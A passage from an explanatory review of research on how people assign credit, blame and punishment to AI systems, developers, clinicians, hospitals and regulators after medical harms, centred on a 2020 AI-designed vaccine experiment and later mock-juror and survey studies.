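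The two outcomes also differ in importance. In a pandemic, a highly effective vaccine could save many lives, while the fever lasts only a few hours for each recipient. Even someone who judged good and bad outcomes by the same standard would give more credit for the vaccine's effectiveness than blame for the fever. To test whether people praise more readily than they blame, researchers would have to match the outcomes, for example by comparing a vaccine that prevents a hundred deaths with one that causes a hundred.

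Another problem is that the 198 readers of the neutral article rated the parties' credit for developing the vaccine without learning how well it worked. Some of the credit may be gratitude that a vaccine existed at all, at a time when the world was waiting for one. The opposite of that gratitude is blame for failing to produce a vaccine, which nobody in the experiment had the chance to assign.

The words "credit" and "blame" may also have affected the ratings. A rating of 0.5 for credit can't be directly compared with a rating of 0.5 for blame, because the two sliders have no common unit. Malle and colleagues argue that people are expected to have reasons for blaming someone, whereas praise needs little justification. Participants might therefore have used the upper half of the slider more freely for credit than for blame, whatever they had read.

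The low blame fits the path model's prediction and these other explanations equally well. The safest conclusion is that people assign little blame to the makers of a useful new vaccine when they hear that it gives some recipients a passing fever, even if an AI is among the makers. The experiment provides no evidence about how much people would blame anyone for a vaccine that caused lasting injury.

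### The government

The government's rating also fell from credit to blame, but by less than the other parties' ratings. Lima and colleagues concluded that the public sees the government as responsible for making sure vaccines are safe, and gives it little praise for a vaccine but blames and punishes it for side effects.

This claim goes further than the ratings support. People blamed the government about as much as they blamed the researchers, and gave it less credit. Suppose the researchers received 0.8 for credit and 0.2 for blame, and the government 0.6 and 0.2 (invented figures that follow the same pattern). The researchers' rating is then 0.6 lower for blame than for credit, and the government's is only 0.4 lower, even though both get the same blame. The gap is smaller for the government because it got less credit. People still gave the government more credit than blame.

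The government's lack of credit for the discovery makes sense, because researchers or SAM did the scientific work in all three versions of the first article. But readers who know that vaccines need official approval can easily see how the government was involved in side effects. The path model goes further and predicts that companies and regulators will get *most* of the blame. The experiment only partly confirms this, because people blamed the government about as much as the researchers.

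It is also unclear how participants understood "the government" in the questionnaire. It could mean the regulator that approves a vaccine, the agency that pays for research, the health service that distributes doses or the politicians in charge. In mid-April 2020 many participants were living under restrictions their governments had imposed, and the US had more deaths from the virus than any other country. Some may have been rating their president or prime minister on the handling of the pandemic. A question about the FDA or its British counterpart could have produced quite different answers.

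The list of other parties may also have affected the government's rating. It included no vaccine manufacturer, and it included the AI's developer only for people who had read about SAM. A participant who thought the manufacturer should have run a longer trial had to assign that blame to another party or leave it out. The roughly 59 people who read about a human-made vaccine with side effects could blame only one institution, the government.

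The closest thing to a test with a named regulator comes from mental health care. Benda, Desai and colleagues surveyed 500 US adults in September 2022 for *Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* (2024). In one scenario, a doctor uses a computer program that links a patient's sleeping disorder to mental health. The patient starts a medication that has bad side effects, and another doctor later finds that the program was wrong. When asked who was to blame, 81.6% of respondents chose the mental health professional, 7% the company that made the program and 1% the government agency that approved it.

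Differences between the two studies may explain why those figures seem to contradict the vaccine experiment. In the survey, a clinician made the decision in person, and the agency had approved the program, not the drug. Respondents could not choose the AI as an answer. They could select as many parties as they liked, yet the published counts add up to exactly 500, as though each person had picked one. If so, the 1% are the people who blamed the agency more than any other party, and many others might have given it some blame if they had been offered a slider.

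Benda and colleagues also asked who had checked that such a program was safe before a hospital started using it. Nearly 46% named the company and only about 6% the government agency. The agency may have received so little blame because few people thought of it as checking for problems. The government's role is more visible with vaccines, since officials announce approvals publicly and the experiment's second article mentioned one. So the government's share of blame for an AI-designed vaccine may depend less on the AI than on how familiar people are with vaccine approval.

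### The AI system, its programmer and its company

Lima and colleagues found no significant difference between the credit and blame people gave the AI system and what they gave its main programmer. People rated the AI only slightly below the human researchers, although they thought it was less aware than any other party of what the vaccine would do. They did not treat the AI as a mere tool whose makers deserve all the credit and blame, because its ratings would then have been close to zero.

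If people thought an AI had little awareness but blamed it as much as its programmer, both psychological theories would have trouble explaining it. The vaccine experiment is weak evidence that people do this. Its comparison between the AI and its programmer combines credit and blame, and about seven in ten of the participants in that comparison were rating credit. Blame was also low for everyone, and parties rated near the bottom of a scale will look alike whatever people think of them. The difference between the AI and its programmer was not statistically significant, but the study may have been too small to detect a real one.

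People might blame an AI and its developer to different degrees if the harm were more serious. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment outside medicine in which participants blamed an AI's developer clearly more than the AI itself.

The 159 participants in that experiment rated an AI, a human and the developer side by side, and they also thought the developer was better able to foresee what would happen. But "developer" may suggest a whole company, while the vaccine questionnaire asked about one programmer. People could reasonably expect more foresight from a firm than from an employee.

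All six parties received credit, as the hybrid view of responsibility implies. But the questionnaire made this result likely, because asking participants to rate each party suggests that each is a reasonable candidate for credit.

### Punishment

Only the 168 people who had read about side effects answered the questions on punishment, and they assigned very little. They assigned slightly more to the government than to the researchers, the health worker, the programmer or the AI system, and these differences were statistically significant. The difference between the government and the AI's company was not statistically significant.

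The preprint describes punishment as vastly lower than "responsibility", a measure that combines credit and blame. Since credit was so high, this comparison exaggerates the gap between punishment and blame alone. A small gap would be unsurprising, because few people would want to fine or dismiss anyone over a few hours of fever.

People blamed the government and the researchers about equally but wanted slightly more punishment for the government. One possible reason is that institutions can pay compensation and change their procedures, while punishing a nurse or a programmer for a fever would seem cruel and achieve nothing. That would also explain why the AI's company ranked next to the government for punishment. The experiment did not ask people for their reasons, so it cannot confirm this. With only about 109 people rating the company, it could also easily have missed a moderate difference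 between the company and the government.

### What has changed since 2020

These data predate the release of ChatGPT by more than two years, and an AI that discovers medicines must have been an abstract idea to most participants. If the mind-perception account is right, people who now talk to AI systems every day and see them plan and carry out long tasks should give an AI like SAM both more credit and more blame. Familiarity could also reduce both, by making an AI's involvement in a vaccine seem too ordinary to mention.

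Public views of vaccines have also changed. No COVID-19 vaccine existed in April 2020. Lima and colleagues note that by the time the journal version came out, several countries had interrupted their vaccination programmes to investigate reports of side effects. A reader today would read a story about a new vaccine with those events in mind, along with five years of argument about who was at fault.

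Lima and colleagues recognise several of these limits. They warn that findings about the coronavirus during the pandemic may not apply to less prominent diseases, and that the results may depend on the role they gave the AI. No published study appears to have repeated the experiment with a serious harm, or with a named regulator or a vaccine manufacturer on the list.

Such a study would not be difficult to run. Researchers could keep the stories about SAM and vary the harm, with one group reading about a passing fever and another about a rare but lasting heart problem. They could also replace "the government" with the FDA and add the manufacturer. If ratings again had a standard deviation of 0.3, researchers would need about 140 people in each group to rate the AI's blame for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between the groups. In the 2020 experiment, about 109 people in total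 rated the AI's blame, and all of them read about the same mild fever.

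## How the vaccine experiment compared the AI system with human researchers

The 370 people who read about SAM, the AI program in the stories, rated both SAM and the human researchers. Having the same people rate both requires fewer participants than using separate groups, but participants could see the comparison and might have adjusted their answers, for example because they felt silly praising software.

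The 202 people who read about a vaccine made without AI also rated the researchers. Comparing their ratings with those of the 370 who read about one made with AI shows whether people give the researchers less credit or blame when an AI is involved.

Neither comparison matches an AI with humans who did the same job. In the AI version, SAM searched for compounds and the researchers synthesized the vaccine, so SAM might get a lower rating because of what it did, because it is a machine, or both. The closest match is between SAM and the researchers in the human version, since each found the compound, but those researchers also made the vaccine.

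### The size of the difference

In the preprint, participants gave the AI less credit and blame than they gave the researchers, by an average of 0.086 (p < .001, meaning that chance alone would produce such a difference in fewer than one in a thousand studies). That is 4.3% of the range if the sliders ran from −1 to 1, as described in the preprint, or 8.6% if they ran from 0 to 1, as described in the journal version. The 0-to-1 scale seems more likely, because it is hard to say what negative credit would mean when blame has its own question.

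The difference is small on either scale. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the shorter scale, a randomly chosen rating of the researchers would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the AI about 58% of the time. On the longer scale, with a standard deviation of 0.6, it would be higher about 54% of the time. With no difference, the figure would be 50%.

The average difference of 0.086 combines credit and blame, which may have behaved differently. Lima and colleagues write in their discussion that the AI got about as much blame as the researchers when both had taken part. About seven in ten of the people who rated the AI were rating credit, so if blame was exactly equal, the AI would have received about 0.12 less credit than the researchers. However, blame was low overall, which left little room for a difference in blame.

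### Finding the compound alone

Participants' ratings of the AI system, SAM, did not detectably differ between the version where it found the best compound by itself and the version where it gave the researchers a set of promising ones to choose from. Mind perception theory predicts that SAM would get more credit and more blame when it was more independent, so this result looks like evidence against the theory.

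This evidence is weak because the groups were small. The table shows estimates of how often the experiment would have detected a true difference of 0.086 between the two versions, the same size as the difference between the AI and the researchers. The calculations use the estimated group sizes and again assume a standard deviation of 0.3 on the shorter scale.

| Ratings of the AI | People, AI version | People, collaboration version | Chance of detecting 0.086 |
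| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit and blame together | 190 | 180 | 79% |
| Credit only | 134 | 127 | 64% |
| Blame only | 56 | 53 | 32% |

For blame, the experiment would have missed a difference of this size about two times in three. It would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference were at least about 0.16, which may be a large part of all the blame people assigned.

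The two stories also differed only in whether the AI system or the human researchers made the final choice of compound. Many readers probably did not notice that the system was more independent in one story than in the other. A stronger test would compare a program that ranks compounds for chemists with one that plans the project, orders the laboratory tests and writes up the results.

The researchers' ratings did not change detectably between versions either. This is more surprising, because the researchers did everything in the human version but only synthesized what SAM had found in the AI version. If this result holds up, giving credit to an AI does not have to reduce the researchers' credit. Readers rated each party on a separate slider, so they could rate both highly. If they had been asked to divide 100 points, any points for SAM would have left fewer for the others. Blame may also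 have stayed the same because readers expect researchers to make sure a vaccine is safe, whoever found the compound, as the path model suggests.

### Who knew what the vaccine would do

Participants thought the AI was less aware than any other party of what the vaccine would do (p < .001 for each comparison). They rated the researchers and the government as the most aware. The AI's awareness rating did not depend on whether it had found the compound alone.

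Participants also rated the parties' awareness of the side effects 0.115 lower than their awareness of the vaccine's effectiveness. This fits the low blame for side effects, since a party could hardly have prevented a fever it could not foresee. But participants rated awareness and blame in the same sitting, so they may have first decided that nobody was at fault and then concluded that nobody could have known.

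Participants rated the AI as the least aware but gave it about as much credit and blame as they gave its programmer. Lima and colleagues say this agrees with their earlier research, in which people held AI systems responsible without considering them aware.

Some participants may have used "credit" and "blame" to mean causing the outcome. People credit a seat belt with saving a life and blame an icy road for a crash without thinking that either knew anything. SAM found the compound, so in that sense it deserves a high rating no matter how little it understood. That would support Giere's distinction between being necessary for an outcome and being morally responsible for it. Researchers could check by also asking how much each party *caused* the result. If participants then rated the AI high on causation and blamed it less than before, the original ratings mostly measured causation.

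"Aware" is also ambiguous, since it can mean being conscious or having information. A reader might rate SAM's awareness low because they are sure it experiences nothing, yet still assume it had calculated the risk of side effects better than any human could. Blaming such a system is less strange, because it had the information that mattered.

It is also possible that few individuals hold both views. The lowest rating in a group can still be above zero, and an average can combine people who disagree. If half the participants saw the AI as fairly aware and blamed it, while the other half saw it as a mere program and did not blame it, the averages would show limited awareness and some blame, even though nobody had blamed something they thought unaware. Testing this would require checking whether the people who rated the AI's awareness lowest also blamed it least, but the preprint compares only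 averages.

### Why the preprint and the journal version disagree

Participants rated their willingness to vaccinate themselves, their children and their elders on a scale from −1 to 1. In the preprint, people were less willing to accept a vaccine if the AI had found its compound alone than if humans had made it without AI. The difference of 0.135 (p < .001) was small, about 7% of the scale, but average willingness was only 0.143. Willingness did not differ significantly between the vaccine from a human-AI collaboration and the one humans made without AI.

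The journal version reports no significant effect of AI on acceptance (p = .096). Its models include a random intercept, which is a separate baseline for each participant. The preprint's analysis appears to lack this.

This invented example with four people shows why that matters.

| Person | Version | Self | Child | Elder | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Human | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
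| B | Human | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | AI | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| D | AI | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

The human group averages 0.4 and the AI group −0.1, a difference of 0.5. Once you know that participant D would refuse the vaccine for herself, her answers about her child and her elders add almost no information, so the twelve answers amount to only four independent pieces of information. A test on the four personal averages gives p = .36, while an analysis that treats all twelve answers as independent gives p = .03. Chance could easily have produced the difference, since the AI group may just have happened to include D.

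The same correction could have made the effect in the real data statistically non-significant. The preprint's F statistic for the three versions was 8.25, giving a p value of about .0003. In the extreme case where each person gave the same answer three times, F would fall to about a third of that, 2.75, and p would rise to about .06.

The claim that the new models caused the change is still an inference. The journal's p value is slightly higher than even the extreme correction produces, so if it refers to the same comparison, something else in the analysis probably changed too. Confirming the cause would require running both analyses on the same data, changing one thing at a time.

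The claim in the journal version's abstract that AI "did not influence vaccine acceptance" is too strong, because with a p value of .096 the data are compatible with no effect or with a modest reluctance. A random intercept mainly changes the uncertainty around a difference, so the difference itself probably stayed close to 0.135.

### People who missed the AI

The attention check could have biased the comparisons between versions. Anyone could fail it by answering that the general public had identified the compound, but only those who had read about SAM could fail it by missing the AI.

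This matters if careless readers and careful ones differ in their attitudes to vaccines. If people who skim articles are also warier of vaccines, the check removes some wary people from the AI groups but leaves similar people in the human group. The AI groups will then look more willing than they should, which could hide a real reluctance. If skimmers instead accept vaccines more readily, the check could make the AI groups look reluctant when they are not.

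The bias was probably small. If Lima and colleagues assigned the original 630 people evenly, each version started with 210. The final groups of 202, 180 and 190 would then mean that the human version lost 8 people, the collaboration version 30 and the AI version 20. If the people lost were 0.3 less willing than the rest, their absence would raise the AI version's average by 0.029 and the human version's by 0.011, so the comparison between the two would be off by less than 0.02. To produce the preprint's whole difference of 0.135, the people lost would have to differ from the rest by more than the entire length of the scale. These figures are only a guide, because random assignment is rarely exactly even.

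Comparing the AI with the researchers within the same story is safer, because each participant rated both. A future experiment could avoid the problem by giving every group an equally hard question about its article, or by keeping all participants in the main analysis.

### Newer evidence on acceptance

No randomised experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people would accept a drug or vaccine made with AI. Recent polls on the subject ask about AI in general terms and rarely include a human-made medicine for comparison.

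Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans are more open to AI for heavy data analysis, such as forecasting the weather and developing medicines, than for personal matters such as religion. In its June 2025 survey of 5,023 US adults (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel W173*, 2025), 66% said that AI should play at least a small role in developing new medicines, but no more than about a third wanted it to play a big role in any of the areas listed. This resembles the preprint's finding that people accepted an AI that helped researchers more readily than one that found the compound alone.

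People may be less willing to take a particular product. Echo Group's *AI Vaccine Trust Gap* (2026) asked 188 adults about an AI-designed vaccine just after the news of the Cambridge trial. If the vaccine passed all its safety trials, 33% would take it, 33% were unsure and 23% preferred traditionally developed vaccines. The sample was small and not nationally representative. The poll did not ask about a new vaccine designed by humans, so it cannot separate distrust of AI from distrust of new vaccines.

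Experiments on related products have had conflicting results. NutraIngredients-Asia's *Move over humans* (2024) reports that Korean consumers rated the trustworthiness of health foods developed with AI at an average of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.33 for conventionally developed foods. But one of the statements they rated described an AI model that identifies ingredients "better than humans", which may have encouraged them to favour the AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated identical medical advice as less reliable when it was labelled as written with an AI's help.

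Public opinion of AI has also changed since 2020. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two survey waves and finds that acceptance of AI fell in five of seven scenarios, which included hiring and stopping a patient's therapy. The share of answers calling AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 24% to 30%. In US polls for Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), the share of adults open to AI in their own health care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026. A repeat of the vaccine experiment today might find more reluctance than the original did, although neither survey shows that people have turned against AI-made medicines.

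Many patients would also want to know that an AI was involved. In Sacred Heart University's *Healthcare and AI Poll* (2025), 86% of 1,500 Americans who had used generative AI in the past year agreed that patients have a right to know if AI helped to develop the drugs they are prescribed. If companies had to disclose this, perhaps in the patient leaflet, people with side effects would learn that an AI system was involved and could blame it.

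## Studies of blame for AI used in diagnosis and treatment

In the vaccine experiment, the AI system finished its work long before anyone received an injection. In a clinic, an AI system produces a result about a particular patient, and a clinician decides what to do with it. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* gives the example of radiology, where an AI suggests a diagnosis from an image and a radiologist confirms or rejects it. According to this review, most legal experts still consider the radiologist responsible for the final decision.

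The path model suggests that laypeople will agree, because a doctor who gets advice from an AI has both the obligation to prevent harm to the patient and the capacity to do so by overruling the advice. In the survey by Benda and colleagues, about four in five respondents blamed the mental health professional when a program was wrong.

Most researchers in this area ask only about the humans and their institutions, but participants in a 2021 experiment also judged the machine.

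### Punishing the machine

In 2017 a committee of the European Parliament proposed giving autonomous machines their own legal status, so that they could pay for damage they caused. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha and colleagues studied how the public would see this proposal. Two of the four researchers, Gabriel Lima and Meeyoung Cha, had also worked on the vaccine experiment.

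The researchers recruited 3,315 US residents and randomly assigned each a story about harm in medicine or war. An AI program, a robot or a human caused the harm, working either under human supervision or with complete autonomy. Participants rated the agent's responsibility, the punishment it deserved and its awareness of what it was doing. They also rated its "associates", the people and firms that existing law could hold liable, such as a manufacturer or supervisor. Participants used four-point scales, apparently numbered 0 to 3.

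| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responsibility | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Awareness | 0.54 | 1.92 |

This experiment compared an AI with a human who had done the same job, which the vaccine experiment did not. Participants gave the machine 0.86 points less responsibility than the human, or 29% of the scale. In the vaccine experiment, the AI's ratings were at most about 9% of the scale below the researchers'. The two figures come from different questions about different harms, but they suggest that the difference may not stay small when the harm is serious and the AI and the human have the same role.

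Participants assigned more responsibility and punishment to autonomous agents than to supervised ones. The effect was tiny, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the ratings. Only 370 people rated the AI in the vaccine experiment, so it could easily have missed an effect that small. Participants held a supervisor more responsible when the machine was supervised, but held the other people associated with the machine more responsible when it was autonomous.

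Before reading the story, participants who were going to judge a machine answered questions about whether punishing it would work, on a five-point scale with zero in the middle. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter the machine (−0.75) or give it what it deserved (−0.89). They were also unwilling to let machines own assets (−0.96), without which a machine cannot pay damages. But they thought a machine could learn from its wrongful actions (0.55). Lima and colleagues conclude that people want to punish machines even though they believe punishment would achieve little and would not allow the conditions that legal punishment requires.

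This contradiction comes partly from averaging different people's answers. The punishment ratings for machines had a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 1.12 if all four answers had been equally popular. The answers must therefore have clustered at the ends of the scale, with many people wanting no punishment and many wanting a lot. People who believed that punishment would deter machines also tended to want more of it (a correlation of 0.34), so some of those who wanted punishment were not the ones who doubted it would work. But the correlation is modest, and Lima and colleagues report that most participants wanted to punish the machine regardless of what they thought punishment would achieve.

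The researchers suggest that people who want to punish the machine may really want to reform it, for instance by having it reprogrammed. Their data give this little support, because people who thought machines could learn from their mistakes did not want more punishment than other people did (a correlation of −0.02).

The published averages also combine medicine with war, so they do not show how much punishment people wanted for a medical AI alone. In the vaccine experiment, people assigned the AI very little punishment for causing a passing fever, whereas the 2021 stories described legal offences. This difference in severity could explain much of the contrast between the results.

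A smaller study with a demographically representative sample of 244 people had similar results. Since then, researchers studying medical AI have mostly set aside the question of punishing the machine and asked which humans people hold responsible.

### Doctors who follow or reject the AI's advice

According to *From Assistance to Autonomy* (Dina, Tent and colleagues, 2026), an early survey by Khullar and colleagues (2021) found that the public mostly holds physicians responsible for harm in AI-assisted care, while physicians more often assign liability to developers and institutions.

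*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports a March 2020 experiment on how an AI system's advice affects blame for the doctor. Participants read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. A hospital's AI system recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a much larger, nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A high rating means a jury would be less likely to hold the doctor liable.

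The team recruited a nationally representative sample of US adults, removed about a third of them, mostly for failing comprehension checks, and analysed the answers of the remaining 1,356. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and analysed the answers of 1,202 US adults (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026). The table lists both sets of results by the dose the patient received.

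| Dose the doctor gave | AI's advice | Rating, 2020 | Rating, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard | Rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard | Rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 |

In a 2020 study, participants rated doctors 1.22 points higher for following the AI's recommendation, whichever dose the patient received, and 0.68 points higher for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI had recommended. Following the AI therefore affected the rating more than following standard practice did. A doctor who rejected a nonstandard recommendation and gave the standard dose was rated 0.54 points lower than one who accepted the recommendation.

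Tacconelli and colleagues describe the pattern as stable over time, and the four cases come in the same order. But the benefit of following the AI fell by about two thirds, to 0.42 points. People may have become less impressed by AI advice, but the later question was also worded differently. The two samples may differ in other ways too, because the team excluded nearly half of its US participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks.

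The 2026 paper also covers Germany, where courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The 248 German physicians were more lenient than laypeople. Their ratings averaged 0.67 points higher than the US public's. They considered a doctor who accepted nonstandard advice about as reasonable as one who accepted standard advice, whereas the 1,358 German laypeople paid more attention to whether the treatment was standard.

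These experiments suggest that people treat an AI's recommendation much like a second opinion, which makes a decision easier to defend. They don't show whether the AI receives the blame that the doctor avoids. Tobia and colleagues did not ask about the AI, its developer or the hospital. People may have thought nobody was at fault.

### When the AI finds what the radiologist missed

AI can also make a doctor's position worse. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led an experiment in which more than 1,300 laypeople acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed in one case and a chest abnormality in the other. The team randomly assigned participants to a version without AI or to one of four versions in which an AI had also examined the scan.

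Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the results for the brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used, compared with nearly three quarters when the AI had found the bleed that the radiologist missed. When the AI had missed it too, half sided with the patient, but Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* that this was not significantly lower than without AI.

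The radiologist made the same error in every version, but the AI's finding changed what jurors knew about whether the error was avoidable. In the path model, an AI that finds the bleed is evidence that the radiologist had the capacity to prevent the harm. It also suggests an obvious alternative, in which the radiologist looks again and the patient gets treatment in time. Spellman thinks alternatives of this kind drive blame.

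Some participants also learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third. If the rate was low, participants may have reasoned that a bleed missed by such a reliable system must have been hard to see. Bernstein thinks that people tend to see AI as magic and have more sympathy for radiologists who contradict it once they know it makes mistakes, but that does not fit this result very well, because here the radiologist and the AI agreed.

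Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up with the same hypothetical case. According to AJMC (2026), mock jurors found that the radiologist had breached a duty in 106 of 142 cases (75%) when the radiologist had read the scan once, but in only 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it twice. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The second reading didn't help the patient, but it showed that the radiologist had taken care.

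No one has run a similar experiment on drug development. But if an AI model warned that a compound could damage the heart and the company went ahead anyway, people would probably blame the company more than if it had not used AI. The warning would show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and it would be in the company's records.

### The hospital's share

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, asked how people judge the hospital rather than the doctor. In their first study, about 300 people, nearly all in the UK, rated a hospital's responsibility for harm to a patient, probably on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 4.67 when a physician alone had caused the harm, 5.10 when a physician and an AI had caused it together, and 5.80 when the AI alone had. People also said they would be more likely to complain or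 take legal action when AI was involved.

The second study had 602 participants and distinguished three ways a physician and an AI can work together. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* explains them. In autonomous collaboration, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In sequential collaboration, the AI produces a result and the physician reviews it or builds on it. In interactive collaboration, the physician makes an independent assessment and combines it with the AI's output.

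| Who was involved | Hospital's responsibility | Likelihood of legal action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI alone | 5.59 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 3.72 |

The hospital's responsibility rating was not significantly lower for sequential collaboration, which is how many people would picture a doctor checking an AI's work, than for an AI acting alone. Only close involvement brought the rating down to about the level for a physician working without AI. Even then, the likelihood of legal action was not clearly lower than for the AI alone (p = .068).

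One explanation is that the hospital chose to use the AI, so people hold it responsible for what happens when no clinician is properly in charge. Another is that people shift some of the blame from the hospital to a physician who is closely involved. The ratings cover only the hospital, so they cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations.

The results also suggest that blame for a medicine might depend on exactly how people worked with an AI system. In the vaccine experiment's collaboration story, SAM proposed compounds and researchers chose among them, which resembles the sequential arrangement. A story closer to the Mprosevir project, in which laboratory results and model predictions informed each other for two years, might protect the company better from blame.

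Dina and colleagues plan a more detailed test with about 300 Romanian adults, who will read about four levels of AI involvement in planning facial surgery. Participants will rate the responsibility of the surgeon, the hospital and the AI developer, and can also attribute an error to unavoidable medical uncertainty. The researchers published their plan in September 2026, before collecting any data.

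### How clinicians divide responsibility for an AI that prescribes

Most of the stories in the studies so far involve an AI that advises. Utah is piloting an AI agent that processes prescription renewals for 192 drugs, so harm from an AI that acts on its own is a practical possibility.

LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, asked 136 US clinicians who can prescribe who would be responsible for such harm. Three quarters were physicians, and most of the others were nurse practitioners. Their answers are expert opinions from people with a personal stake, and they do not show what the public thinks.

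Each clinician read four scenarios in which an AI agent issued a new prescription and the patient had a serious adverse reaction. In two, the AI acted without alerting anyone. In the other two, it escalated the case to a clinician for review, and the clinician agreed with the prescription. Within each pair, the AI had low confidence in its decision in one scenario and high confidence in the other. The clinicians rated five parties from 0 to 5: the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the patient's clinician and the patient.

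The clinicians gave the three organizations more responsibility than the two individuals when the AI had acted without escalating. The results are less clear for cases in which the AI escalated. LaRocco and colleagues report that the organizations' average was significantly higher in all four scenarios, but they make an exception for those cases in their chart's caption.

Both statements can be true if they compare different things. The average for individuals includes the patient, who always received the lowest rating. Suppose the clinician gets 4 points, the patient 1 and each organization 3 (invented figures). The organizations then average 3 and the individuals 2.5, although the clinician has the highest rating. The actual gap between the two averages was smallest when an unsure AI had escalated the case and the clinician had approved the prescription.

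The AI's confidence also affected how participants assigned responsibility, though these comparisons were exploratory. When the AI had not escalated, participants assigned the company 0.29 points more responsibility if the AI had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When it had escalated, they assigned the clinician 0.16 points less if the AI had been confident. The second result resembles the mock jurors' leniency towards doctors who follow an AI's advice.

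Self-interest may explain some of the preference for blaming organizations. Several respondents worried that liability would fall on clinicians by default, and one would refuse to use AI if clinicians bore any responsibility. Most respondents also came from a single university hospital system. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of earlier research, found no clear consensus among physicians elsewhere about who should be legally responsible for an AI's mistakes.

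Laypeople might well judge the escalated cases differently. Khullar and colleagues found that the public was more likely than physicians to hold the physician responsible, and a clinician who has reviewed and signed off a prescription is an obvious person to blame. Researchers could test this by giving the same four scenarios to a public sample and adding the AI, which LaRocco and colleagues left out, to the list.

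### Why patients want a doctor behind the decision

Interviews can record people's reasons, which rating scales don't. For *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 men with localized prostate cancer at a Belgian university hospital, then spoke with 16 patients, mostly in focus groups, and interviewed 11 physicians.

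Most of the men in the survey thought AI could improve diagnosis, but only 45% wanted it in their own care, and 45% were unsure. Of the 28 who were unsure or unwilling, about half were highly concerned about accountability and errors.

In the discussions, patients wanted an identifiable person to be responsible. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." They were also more willing to accept a physician's mistakes than an AI's. Koshmanova and colleagues link this to the physician's ability to explain and justify a decision, and not necessarily to a belief among patients that physicians made fewer errors.

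This reason differs from those in the psychological theories. In the path model, blame depends on who could have prevented the harm, and in mind perception theory it depends on how much of a mind the AI seems to have. These patients were also thinking about who would face them afterwards and account for the decision. An AI system that foresaw every side effect could still be unable to do that. If the public thinks about medicines in the same way, people may look for a spokesperson, a regulator or a chief executive to answer for an AI-designed vaccine, even if they believe the AI made the error.

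The physicians accepted that they were still responsible but disliked being responsible for systems whose design they did not control. One radiologist said it would be better if developers took responsibility, and that AI was not worth the money if radiologists still had to supervise everything. Another complained that the software always gives an answer and never returns "don't know".

Not all patients wanted to hear about the AI. One compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools he would not ask about. He saw the AI as an instrument and held the professional who used it responsible for the result.

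The men in the survey were about 67 on average, and nearly half said they were unfamiliar with AI. The interview guide also included a question about whether responsibility should lie with the doctor, the AI developer or both, which did little to prompt patients to think of the hospital or the regulator. Koshmanova and colleagues acknowledge that the way they posed the question may partly explain the emphasis on physicians.

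### Trust in approval and blame for the regulator

Researchers at the University of Michigan and Michigan State University surveyed 3,000 US adults about medical AI. *Factors influencing public confidence in AI-driven healthcare* (Brady, 2026) reports that respondents were 32.5% more likely to trust an AI that performed at least as well as a medical professional, and 18.4% more likely to book a visit with an AI if a clinician was present. FDA approval also increased trust, though Brady gives no figure for it.

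FDA approval can increase people's trust in a product without making them think about the regulator, so those who rely on the approval may not blame the FDA if the product harms them. A diner may feel safer because a restaurant displays a hygiene certificate, yet blame the kitchen and not the inspector if the food makes her ill. Similarly, only 1% of respondents to Benda and colleagues' survey blamed the agency that had approved the faulty program.

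Trust and blame also concern different questions. Before treatment, a patient wants to know whether a product is likely to work, and approval is useful evidence of that. After an injury, she wants to know who did something wrong. Approval could then increase blame for the regulator, whose duty was to check the product, and reduce blame for the company, which can say that it met every requirement. But it could also increase blame for the company if people suspect that it withheld data to get the approval.

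The mock-juror experiments do not rule out these possibilities. Tobia and colleagues told all their participants that the AI system had the relevant approvals, so they could not compare approved and unapproved systems. They also asked participants only about the doctor.

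## Experiments and polls on harm by AI outside medicine

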